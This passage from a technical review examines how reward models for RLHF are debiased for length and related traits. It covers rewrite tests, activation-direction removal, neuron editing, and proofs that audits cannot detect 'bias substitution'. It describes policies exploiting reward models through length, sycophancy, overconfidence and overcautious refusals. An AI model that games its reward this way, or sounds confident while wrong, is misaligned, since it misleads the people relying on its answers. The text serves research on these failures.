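Light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, had no effect, which is consistent with the linear model. The two best models reached about 50% in the middle column, as random scores would. Every model was also close to chance on RewardBench, so we can't tell from these figures whether a model judges content or hardly anything. The test also couldn't detect overcorrection, because a model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%.

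The policies provide better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained one policy with the original reward model and another with the fully fine-tuned one, then compared both with Llama-2-7B-chat. Fine-tuning the reward model raised the length-corrected win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and the uncorrected rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, although the answers were only about half as long. It is unclear how reward models with near-chance accuracy on RewardBench produced such a large improvement. The original model's length bias may have done so much damage that removing it helped even without better judgement of content.

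An improved policy may still have exchanged one bias for another. None of the thirty debiasing works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough about other traits to rule this out.

### Tests with an independent rewriter

A reward model trained on one language model's edits may learn patterns specific to that model instead of the intended attribute. GPT-4o, for instance, might lengthen answers with the same few connecting phrases. A reward model that learned to penalise those phrases would show no length effect on GPT-4o's rewrites but could still reward any other kind of padding.

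Bharadwaj and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because GPT-4o wrote both the training edits and the test edits. RewardBench provided independent text, but it measures overall accuracy, not the effect of any one attribute. Similarly, Kim and colleagues trained on GPT-4o-mini's edits and tested on natural pairs, in which length and content vary together.

Crome comes closest to an independent test, because Srivastava and colleagues did not train on the transformations in reWordBench. They also repeated the training with edits from a different language model, Gemma-3-27B, instead of Gemini. Crome's accuracy on reWordBench was then 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for an ordinary model. It led on 18 of the 23 transformations, down from 21 with Gemini's edits, so the benefit does not depend on Gemini's style. But reWordBench measures whether the better answer still scores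 higher, and a model can do well on it while giving a small bonus for length that rarely changes the ranking.

None of the three studies measured the effect of length on paired rewrites from a second, independent rewriter. This test would be easy to add. The developer would train on GPT-4o's edits as before, then estimate the average effect on pairs from another language model and on a few hundred pairs edited by people. If the effect fell from 0.5 points to zero on GPT-4o's pairs but only to 0.4 on the others, the reward model would have learned little beyond recognising GPT-4o's padding.

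## Removing the attribute inside the model

These tests change the text of a response and compare scores. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and edit the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes from the text, without retraining the model. A model can represent length without using it, but if removing the part of the activations that represents length changes the scores, the model was using that part.

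### Encoding and use

The reward head, the layer that turns the final activation $h$ into a score, usually takes a weighted sum of the entries in $h$, so $r = w \cdot h$ with fixed weights $w$. Suppose $h$ had only two entries, quality and length, with weights 1 and 0. The activation would contain the length, but the score would not depend on it.

A model encodes an attribute if the attribute can be predicted from the model's activations, and uses it if the attribute affects the score. The standard test for encoding is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of this method. A probe that predicts length perfectly shows that the model encodes length, but not that the model uses it.

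A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. In the earlier example, the model's score is minus the squared deviation from the average length. If $h$ contains only the squared deviation, no linear function of it predicts length, yet length determines the score. If the head is linear, the score is itself a linear function of $h$, so a failed probe on the final activation implies little more than zero correlation between score and length.

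*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls. Removing the property should change behaviour more than removing the same amount of random information does, and putting the property back should restore the original behaviour.

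### Projecting out a length direction

Fein and colleagues applied this idea to the five reward models in their GSM8K verbosity test. They averaged the final activations of the verbose correct solutions and of the concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}.$$

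To score a new response, they subtract the part of its activation that lies along $p$ and pass the result to the reward head:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With a linear head, the edited score is

$$r_{\text{null}} = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

The correction is the response's component along the length direction $p$ times the head's weight on that direction, $w \cdot p$. If $w \cdot p = 0$, the edit doesn't change the reward, even if $p$ predicts length well.

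The edit makes the average activation the same for the verbose and concise solutions used to estimate $p$, so a linear head gives both groups the same average score. Because this result is guaranteed, only results on other responses are informative.

The table shows these results. The accuracy gap is the accuracy with verbose correct answers minus the accuracy with concise ones, and the correlation is the pooled Spearman correlation between score and length.

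| Reward model | Accuracy gap in points, before → after | Correlation on RewardBench 2, before → after | Accuracy on RewardBench 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Allen 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4% → 89.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
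| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8% → 69.0% |

For DeBERTa, the correlation and the accuracy gap both fell to almost nothing. In the four recent models, the gap shrank but the correlation rose. These models had penalised verbose answers, so removing the penalty raised the scores of long responses. An auditor who looked only at the correlation would have rejected an edit that made the Allen model much less sensitive to verbosity. But the same language model wrote the verbose solutions used to find the direction and those used to test the edit, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of padding.

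Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the Allen model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues show that the average loss is significantly smaller than 5 points, but a 5-point margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

After removing one direction, they also measured how well a linear classifier could still distinguish verbose from concise solutions. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random verbose solution above a random concise one, so 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.51 for the Allen model, 0.59 for Skywork Llama 8B, 0.66 for Skywork Qwen 8B and 0.77 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B. Among these four models, those with lower scores had larger remaining accuracy gaps. The comparison is rough because the direction removed here came from a classifier instead of a difference of means, but it illustrates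 that how clearly a model encodes length can differ from how much it uses length.

### Best-of-n selection after removal

For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues estimated a new direction by comparing the two longest responses with the two shortest for each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts, which had 64 responses each. On 512 other prompts, the mean absolute within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04; after post-hoc calibration, it was 0.12. On GSM8K, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Most of the GSM8K change came from DeBERTa, and the average for the other four models fell from 0.020 to 0.007.

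The effects on the selected answers were mixed:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate against the unedited model's choices | GSM8K accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| Allen 8B | 46.2% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.8% | 65.8% → 65.7% |

Average GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, where win rates are corrected for length, four models chose better answers after the edit. The Allen model chose significantly worse ones, even though its correlation with length moved closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011. Its slight preference for shorter answers may have been justified. The longest and shortest responses to a prompt also differ in more than length, so the edit may have removed some information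 about quality.

### Shared directions

A small calculation shows what happens when the estimated direction includes quality. Let $q$ and $l$ be perpendicular directions for quality and length, each of length 1, and take a model that scores only quality, so $w = q$. If the verbose answers used to estimate the direction were also better, the result might be $p = 0.6q + 0.8l$. Removing $p$ from the activation has the same effect as changing the head's weights to

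$$w - (w \cdot p)\,p = q - 0.6\,(0.6q + 0.8l) = 0.64q - 0.48l.$$

The edited model responds only 64% as strongly to quality, and it now penalises length, which the original model ignored.

This method worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and estimated a direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, removing the direction made the Allen model less likely to switch from a right answer to the user's wrong one (50.0% to 36.2%), but also less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the user's right one (82.6% to 37.2%). On multiple-choice mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The direction represents agreement, which is useful when the user is right. By contrast, hedging phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average,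 and removing a direction for them almost eliminated this drop.

Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as resistant. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that particular language models found unusually predictable, with correlations of up to 0.37. They argue that this signal is too entangled with content for one direction to capture. The evidence for resistance is weaker here than for sycophancy, because a linear classifier could barely detect style in four of the five models after one direction was removed. The result for length was much the same.

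Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, found a more drastic loss of accuracy when they tried to remove the effect of Markdown formatting. They took the average difference in activations between formatted and plain versions of the same response and subtracted it in several layers. The six reward models they tested had average accuracies of 66.5% to 70.5% on RM-Bench before the subtraction and 47.6% to 59.5% after it. They attribute the drop to entanglement. Two of the models also overcorrected, with accuracy above 80% when the wrong answer had the better formatting and about 20% when the right answer did.

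A narrower edit did less damage. Sun and colleagues set ten formatting features to zero in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points where formatting favoured the wrong answer and fell by 5.1 points where it favoured the right one. The accuracy gap between the two cases shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the bias remained.

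### Fixing neurons at their medians

CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edits individual neurons throughout the network. It uses 500 examples to find the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative Spearman correlations with each of five attributes: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the prompt. When the model scores a response, CIRM replaces the activations of these neurons with their median values.

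The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis. If $m$ stands for the chosen neurons and $m^*$ for their medians, the difference in score between two responses becomes

$$r(x, y_1, m^*) - r(x, y_2, m^*).$$

Any effect of length through these neurons is the same for both responses and cancels out. Any effect through other parts of the model remains, as the paper acknowledges. Also, selecting neurons by their correlation with an attribute finds those that encode it, which may not be the ones that affect the score.

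The paper tests two reward models on ordinary pairs of responses. It also tests policies trained on pairs that the reward models labelled, and it corrects the policies' win rates for length. It does not test either on paired rewrites.

| Measure | GRM, before → after | FsfairX, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench where the shorter response is better | 89.3% → 89.4% | 77.9% → 78.0% |
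| Labelled pairs in which the longer response wins | 54.9% → 51.7% | 63.2% → 63.4% |
| Win rate of Llama-3-8B policy | 37.5% → 41.9% | 37.8% → 39.5% |
| Win rate of Gemma-2-9b policy | 58.8% → 59.2% | 55.3% → 57.8% |

The edit slightly reduced GRM's tendency to pick longer responses but left FsfairX's unchanged, possibly because it changed only 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, compared with 21,500 in GRM. The policies trained with FsfairX still improved. The evidence for CIRM therefore comes mainly from the trained policies, and the improvement with FsfairX probably had little to do with length bias.

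### Separating the representation in training

CausalRM, described in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), builds the separation into the reward model. It maps the final activation to two shorter lists of numbers, a "causal" part $z^c$ with 128 entries and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ with 512. The reward head receives only $z^c$. A second head, the adversary, is trained to predict the raters' choices from $z^{nc}$, while the rest of the network is trained to prevent this. Other loss terms limit how much information each part holds and penalize errors in reconstructing the original activation from the two parts together.

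This design does not directly remove length from the causal part. If raters like long answers, length helps predict their choices. The preference loss then trains the network to put length into $z^c$, and the adversary trains it to keep length out of $z^{nc}$. The paper proves that $z^c$ can recover the true reward-relevant factors, but only if the learned representation stays the same across environments that differ in spurious factors. No term in the training loss enforces this condition.

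The empirical results are better than this argument might suggest. Yang and colleagues grouped the chosen responses to mathematics problems by length and computed the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy and 0.12 for ODIN. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13. This measure can detect curved relationships that a correlation misses, but quality can still confound it.

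Another test came closer to an intervention by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and 30% of both kinds in the test data. Compared with versions trained and tested without the phrase, CausalRM's accuracy on the main test sets was 1.7 points lower, and an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. If the phrase was added independently to each test response, only 42% of pairs had it in exactly one response, so the drop among those pairs was probably about 4 points for CausalRM and 27 for the ordinary model.

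The study includes a paired test, but it tests correctness rather than length. Replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's score in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 65.0%. Policies trained with CausalRM also solved more problems (74.0% against 67.8% on the main mathematics tests). These results show that CausalRM is a better reward model, but not that it ignores length. *BiasReducer* (2026) addresses named attributes more directly. It trains specific dimensions to represent length, sycophancy and confidence, and uses a separate term for changes that all controlled rewrites share.

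### Remaining routes

If removing a component changes the scores, the component contributed to them, at least for the responses tested. The model may still use the attribute even if the scores stay the same, because when several components carry the same information, removing one can leave the behaviour intact (Che and Li, 2026, *Does the Model Use the Feature?*). Length is easy to recompute from the text, so an edit to early neurons could well miss other copies of it.

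A large edit can also produce effects that do not occur in normal use. Che and Li re-examined a Gemma model feature that activates on unfamiliar names. Amplifying it strongly made the model decline to answer questions, but setting it to values that occur on ordinary inputs had almost no effect. CIRM's medians reduce this risk because each neuron keeps a typical value, though the combination of values may still be unusual.

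Even at the final layer, where everything that affects the score must pass through $h$, removing an average direction does not guarantee invariance. Suppose that lengthening response $i$ changes its activation by

$$v_i = c_i\,p + u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is perpendicular to $p$ and averages zero over all responses. Removing $p$ eliminates the first term, but the score still changes by $w \cdot u_i$. These changes average zero but can differ between types of prompt, so checking the edited model still requires new pairs of long and short rewrites.

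Further training can also lead a model to encode the attribute in new directions. In a synthetic model studied in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), penalising a spurious direction during training led the network to rebuild the same feature in perpendicular directions. Repeatedly finding and erasing the new directions eventually destroyed the feature the model was supposed to use, and accuracy fell to chance.

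## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward

Removing a direction from a reward model changes its scores, which developers then use to train a policy. During training, the policy writes new responses, and a correlation measured on the audit data may not hold for them.

### How a correlation becomes a drift

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far optimisation moves an attribute. Let $a$ be the attribute's value for a response to one prompt. Its average under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ differs from its average under the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by

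$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[a] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[a] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(a,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

where the covariance and the mean on the right are over the starting policy's responses. When $\beta$ is large, so that optimisation is weak, the right-hand side is close to $\operatorname{Cov}(a, r)/\beta$. A zero correlation therefore does predict something about training. If it holds within prompts, on the starting policy's own responses, a little optimisation will hardly move the attribute.

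With more optimisation, rare high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose half of a policy's answers are short and score 0. Of the long answers, 90% score −0.5 and 10% score 3. Long answers average −0.15, and the correlation between length and score is −0.10. With $\beta = 10$, the share of long answers falls slightly, from 50% to 49.8%. With $\beta = 1$, it rises to 72%. The same reversal occurs in best-of-n selection, which picks a long answer 34% of the time with n = 8 and 81% of the time with n = 32.

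The reason is that the relevant covariance changes along the way. Write $t = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation and $\pi_t$ for the optimal policy at that strength. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[a] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_t}(a, r).$$

At each stage, the attribute changes according to its covariance with the score across the responses the policy writes at that stage. An audit of the starting policy measures this covariance only at $t = 0$.

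Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's log-probabilities, compared with the starting model's, serve as an implicit reward. In the two datasets, the preferred answers were on average only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long, well outside the usual range of the data.

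Lamparth and colleagues report that the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on the trained policy's answers. Even when Park and colleagues added a length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on those answers in 11 of 12 settings (correlations of about 0.44 to 0.61 in absolute value). DPO may be especially prone to this because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can grow simply because an answer is longer.

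### Linear reliance

Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens when a developer corrects a reward using one set of responses and a policy then produces another. They collect the tracked attributes of a response, such as length and stated confidence, in a vector $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$. The linear reliance of a reward $r$ on these attributes is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

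with both averages over the audit data. These are the weights in the best linear approximation to the score. For a single attribute, with all means at zero, $g$ is the slope $\rho\,\sigma_s/\sigma_a$, which is zero exactly when the correlation is.

With several attributes, reliance and correlation can differ. If bold type has a correlation of 0.5 with length, the rewards from a model that scores only bold type will correlate with length even though the model doesn't rely on it.

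The basic correction subtracts the attribute's estimated contribution:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

On the audit data, this correction sets the weight on attribute $i$ to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. On other data it may do neither, unless the reward is linear in the tracked attributes. In a simulation with a curved reward for one attribute, Lamparth and colleagues changed only that attribute's average in the audit data. The estimated weight changed sign, and a correction that had improved the policy made it worse.

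### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing the optimal policy for the original reward with the optimal policy for the corrected reward, using the same starting policy and the same $\beta$ for both. The outcome depends on the answers' average true quality and on the average of every tracked nuisance attribute except the one the developer corrected.

| Outcome | True quality | Other nuisance attributes |
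|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | None changes |
| Success with drift | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | None changes |
| No effect | Stays the same | None changes |

"Overcorrection" here means any correction that lowers quality without changing another nuisance attribute, for instance because the corrected attribute was partly informative about quality. It is not limited to cases where the reward model penalises what it used to reward.

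Lamparth and colleagues' paper takes its title from bias substitution, in which a policy that can no longer gain from one nuisance attribute gains from another. This can happen because nuisance attributes tend to correlate with each other. For example, hedged answers are often longer than confident ones, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

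### One audit and several policies

A small example shows how an audit can miss this. Suppose each response has a length, a stated confidence and a quality, and the reward model adds the three together. In the audit data, the three attributes are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward's reliance on length is 1, so subtracting length leaves a corrected reward of confidence plus quality. The corrected reward has zero correlation with length, and its correlation with quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71, so the correction seems to have worked.

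Now let the starting policy's responses have the same means and variances but different correlations. For a linear reward with weights $c$ and a starting policy with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, optimisation moves the averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$. If confidence and quality are uncorrelated, the correction changes average confidence by $-\Sigma_{AC}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{AQ}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{AC}$ and $\Sigma_{AQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. With $\beta = 1$, five starting policies give five outcomes:

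| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with drift |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In the bias substitution row, longer answers are less confident, so the original reward for length kept confidence down. Removing that reward lets confidence rise. It also lowers quality, because longer answers are slightly better.

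The audit is identical in every row because the reward model, the correction and the audit data are the same throughout. This proves Lamparth and colleagues' insufficiency theorem. For any fixed $\beta > 0$, there are four starting policies that lead respectively to success, success with drift, bias substitution and overcorrection, while the joint distribution of the original score, the corrected score, true quality and all the attributes on the audit data stays the same. So no statistic computed from that distribution, such as a correlation or ranking accuracy, can distinguish the four outcomes, even when the true quality of every audited response is known.

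The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the table has −0.5. With +0.5, confidence falls from 1.5 to 1 after the correction, so the policy exploits it less. This still meets the definition of substitution, because any change qualifies. The theorem holds with either sign, but only the negative one matches the idea of a policy moving from one bias to another.

The theorem also requires audit data that do not come from the starting policy. If the data do come from that policy and $\beta$ is known, an auditor can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate averages under the optimal policy without training anything. This works only when optimisation is modest. If scores within a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $n$ weighted responses give about as precise an estimate as $n\,e^{-(s/\beta)^2}$ responses sampled directly from the optimal policy.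 For 10,000 weighted responses, that is about 3,700 when $\beta = s$ but only about one when $\beta = s/3$.

An impossibility result of this kind shows that an audit can fail to predict the outcome, not that it usually does, so audits can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

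In practice, though, the starting policy matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes training several Pythia and Llama models with the same set of public reward models, three times for each combination. The reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting policy. These experiments did not test corrections for a nuisance attribute.

### Adding the policies' own responses

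In a counterpart sufficiency theorem, Lamparth and colleagues show that an auditor can always identify the outcome if the auditor also has responses from both optimised policies, their true quality, and a list of the attributes that count as nuisances. The theorem holds under mild conditions. Rewards and attributes must be bounded on the starting policy's responses, no tracked attribute may duplicate a combination of the others, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed.

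This theorem nearly restates the definitions. The outcomes depend only on changes in average quality and average attributes, so anyone who measures those changes can read the outcome from the table. Its value is practical, since developers can use it to decide which numbers to report.

The scale of the scores can also change the answer. In the example above, the correction reduces the standard deviation of the scores on the audit data from 1.73 to 1.41, so the same $\beta$ gives weaker optimisation. If the developer stretches the corrected scores back to their original spread, confidence rises by 0.22 even for the starting policy in the "success" row, and that row becomes a success with drift. This change does not affect ranking accuracy, because stretching the scores leaves their order unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the standard deviation of the scores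 before and after a correction.

They also suggest applying only a fraction of the correction when quality falls. If some fraction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too large; otherwise, the correction probably removed something informative. In the "overcorrection" row, half the correction lowers quality by 0.25 points and the full correction lowers it by 0.5, so no fraction helps.

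### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To look for bias substitution in a real language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork Llama 8B, one of the recent reward models in the earlier tests, minus a length penalty:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}(y)}{100}.$$

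The training runs used penalties $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds per penalty and 600 steps per run. The trained policies then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which they had to answer in their own words. For each TriviaQA answer, they also stated the probability that it was right.

| Measure | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
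|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers changed to wrong after a user's doubt | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

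At $\lambda = 8$, the policy gave shorter answers, as intended, but was also more confident and more often wrong. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution. The changes at $\lambda = 4$ are in the same direction but near or below the threshold of significance.

The harm is clearer than the mechanism. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Learning to sound more certain would not by itself make a policy less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, or whether the penalised policies refused to answer more often. Results also seem to have varied a lot between seeds, since the 95% interval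 for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

The experiment also doesn't test a reward with zero correlation. The penalties were fixed in advance rather than estimated from audit data. This reward model only slightly preferred longer answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and training without a penalty added just 12 tokens to the average answer. Deducting 8 points per 100 tokens may therefore have overcorrected, leaving a strong preference for short answers. A closer test would choose $\lambda$ so that the within-prompt correlation between reward and length is zero on the starting model's answers, then train with that value and measure the same outcomes.

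Lamparth and colleagues cite another case that loosely fits the same pattern. Miao and colleagues trained policies with a length penalty of the same form and found that win rates still declined late in training. They attributed the decline to overly cautious refusals, but they relied on examples and did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

### Thirty debiasing works

None of the thirty debiasing works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to establish success without drift. They fall into three groups:

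| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Policies improved, but the other nuisance attributes were not adequately tracked | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the method's effect on the quality of a policy's answers | 13 |

Not all five works in the top row proposed a method that failed. Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration and Fein and colleagues' removal of a length direction are there because of the re-evaluation, but both methods also improved some policies. Bu and colleagues' work is there because a baseline that balanced the training data failed, not because the method they proposed did. With Singhal and colleagues' balanced data, the policy won 44% of comparisons with the standard policy on one dataset and 57% on another.

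In the remaining case, a summarisation task, Park and colleagues' length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% in one setting. They describe the drop as not significant, but Lamparth and colleagues disagree. With 256 answers per policy, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports Lamparth and colleagues' view. But it is one of about a dozen comparisons, each from a single training run.

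The middle row has twelve works, including *ODIN*. Only a few of them measured any trait of the policies' answers other than quality, and that trait was usually length. Crome's developers also counted refusals of harmless requests, and the refusal rate was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with an ordinary reward model. None of the thirty works measured the policies' confidence.

We can infer little from this gap in the evidence about how often bias substitution occurs. Most of the twelve may well be successes. The standard is also strict, because a correction that improves answers will usually change some of their other traits.

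### What policy tests require

A policy test needs a measure of true quality, and the result can depend on which measure the developer picks. If MMLU were the only measure, the penalty in the GRPO experiment would appear to do no damage. Human raters and language-model judges are more general measures, but they may share the biases of the preference data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that when reward models are judged by the policies they produce, the training and the evaluation both rely on human approval, so their errors will be correlated. It adds that such tests are expensive and noisy, and that the results may depend on the training algorithm, the network and the amount of compute.

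The developer must also decide in advance which attributes to track. If a policy shifts from length to flattery and nobody measures flattery, the policy will still pass the test. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel". Choosing the attributes also takes judgement, because many are partly informative. A policy that gets more answers right should also be more confident, so it would be a mistake to count that confidence as drift.

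Averages can also hide changes. If a policy used to write 200 words for every prompt and now writes 100 words for half of them and 300 for the other half, its average length has not changed.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating an attribute as unchanged when its drift lies within the margin of error. As in correlation audits, this makes it easier to find no effect with a smaller sample. In the GRPO experiment, they report no significant change in sycophancy. But the intervals for the share of right answers that the policy abandoned were 52% to 64% without a penalty and 54% to 66% at $\lambda = 8$, so sycophancy could have increased by several points. An equivalence test with a margin set beforehand would avoid this problem.

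Despite these limits, a basic policy test is feasible. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n selection or a short training run with at least two unrelated starting policies, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality.

### Policy tests and rewrite tests

A rewrite test measures whether the score changes when only the attribute does, while a policy test measures how optimisation changes a particular starting policy. Either test can show an effect when the other shows none.

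Take again the reward $S = Q + bA$, where quality $Q$ and length $A$ have a correlation of 0.3 among the starting policy's normally distributed answers. Optimisation moves average length by $(0.3 + b)/\beta$ and average quality by $(1 + 0.3b)/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the model that ignores length compares with the decorrelated model as follows:

| Weight on length, $b$ | Effect of length in an ideal rewrite test | Change in the policy's length | Change in the policy's quality |
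|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +1 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.91 |

Optimising against the invariant model makes the policy's answers longer, even though the model passes the rewrite test, because the policy's better answers are longer. Average length does not change under the decorrelated model, which fails the test. A developer who only wants to keep answers at their present length could reasonably choose the decorrelated model and accept a 9% smaller gain in quality. But if the starting policy's long answers were no better than its short ones, optimising against the decorrelated model would make answers shorter.

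A policy test also cannot detect a bias that the policy has no chance to exploit. If the starting policy almost never flatters the user, a reward for flattery will have little effect at first, although it could matter a great deal for another policy or after longer training. An auditor can reveal the bias immediately by rewriting responses to add flattery.

When a policy's answers get longer during training, the developer can investigate why by rewriting them. A language model lengthens and shortens answers from several stages of training, and the reward model scores the results. If padding raises the scores, the reward model rewards length itself. If it does not, the answers probably got longer because of better content or another attribute that tends to accompany length.
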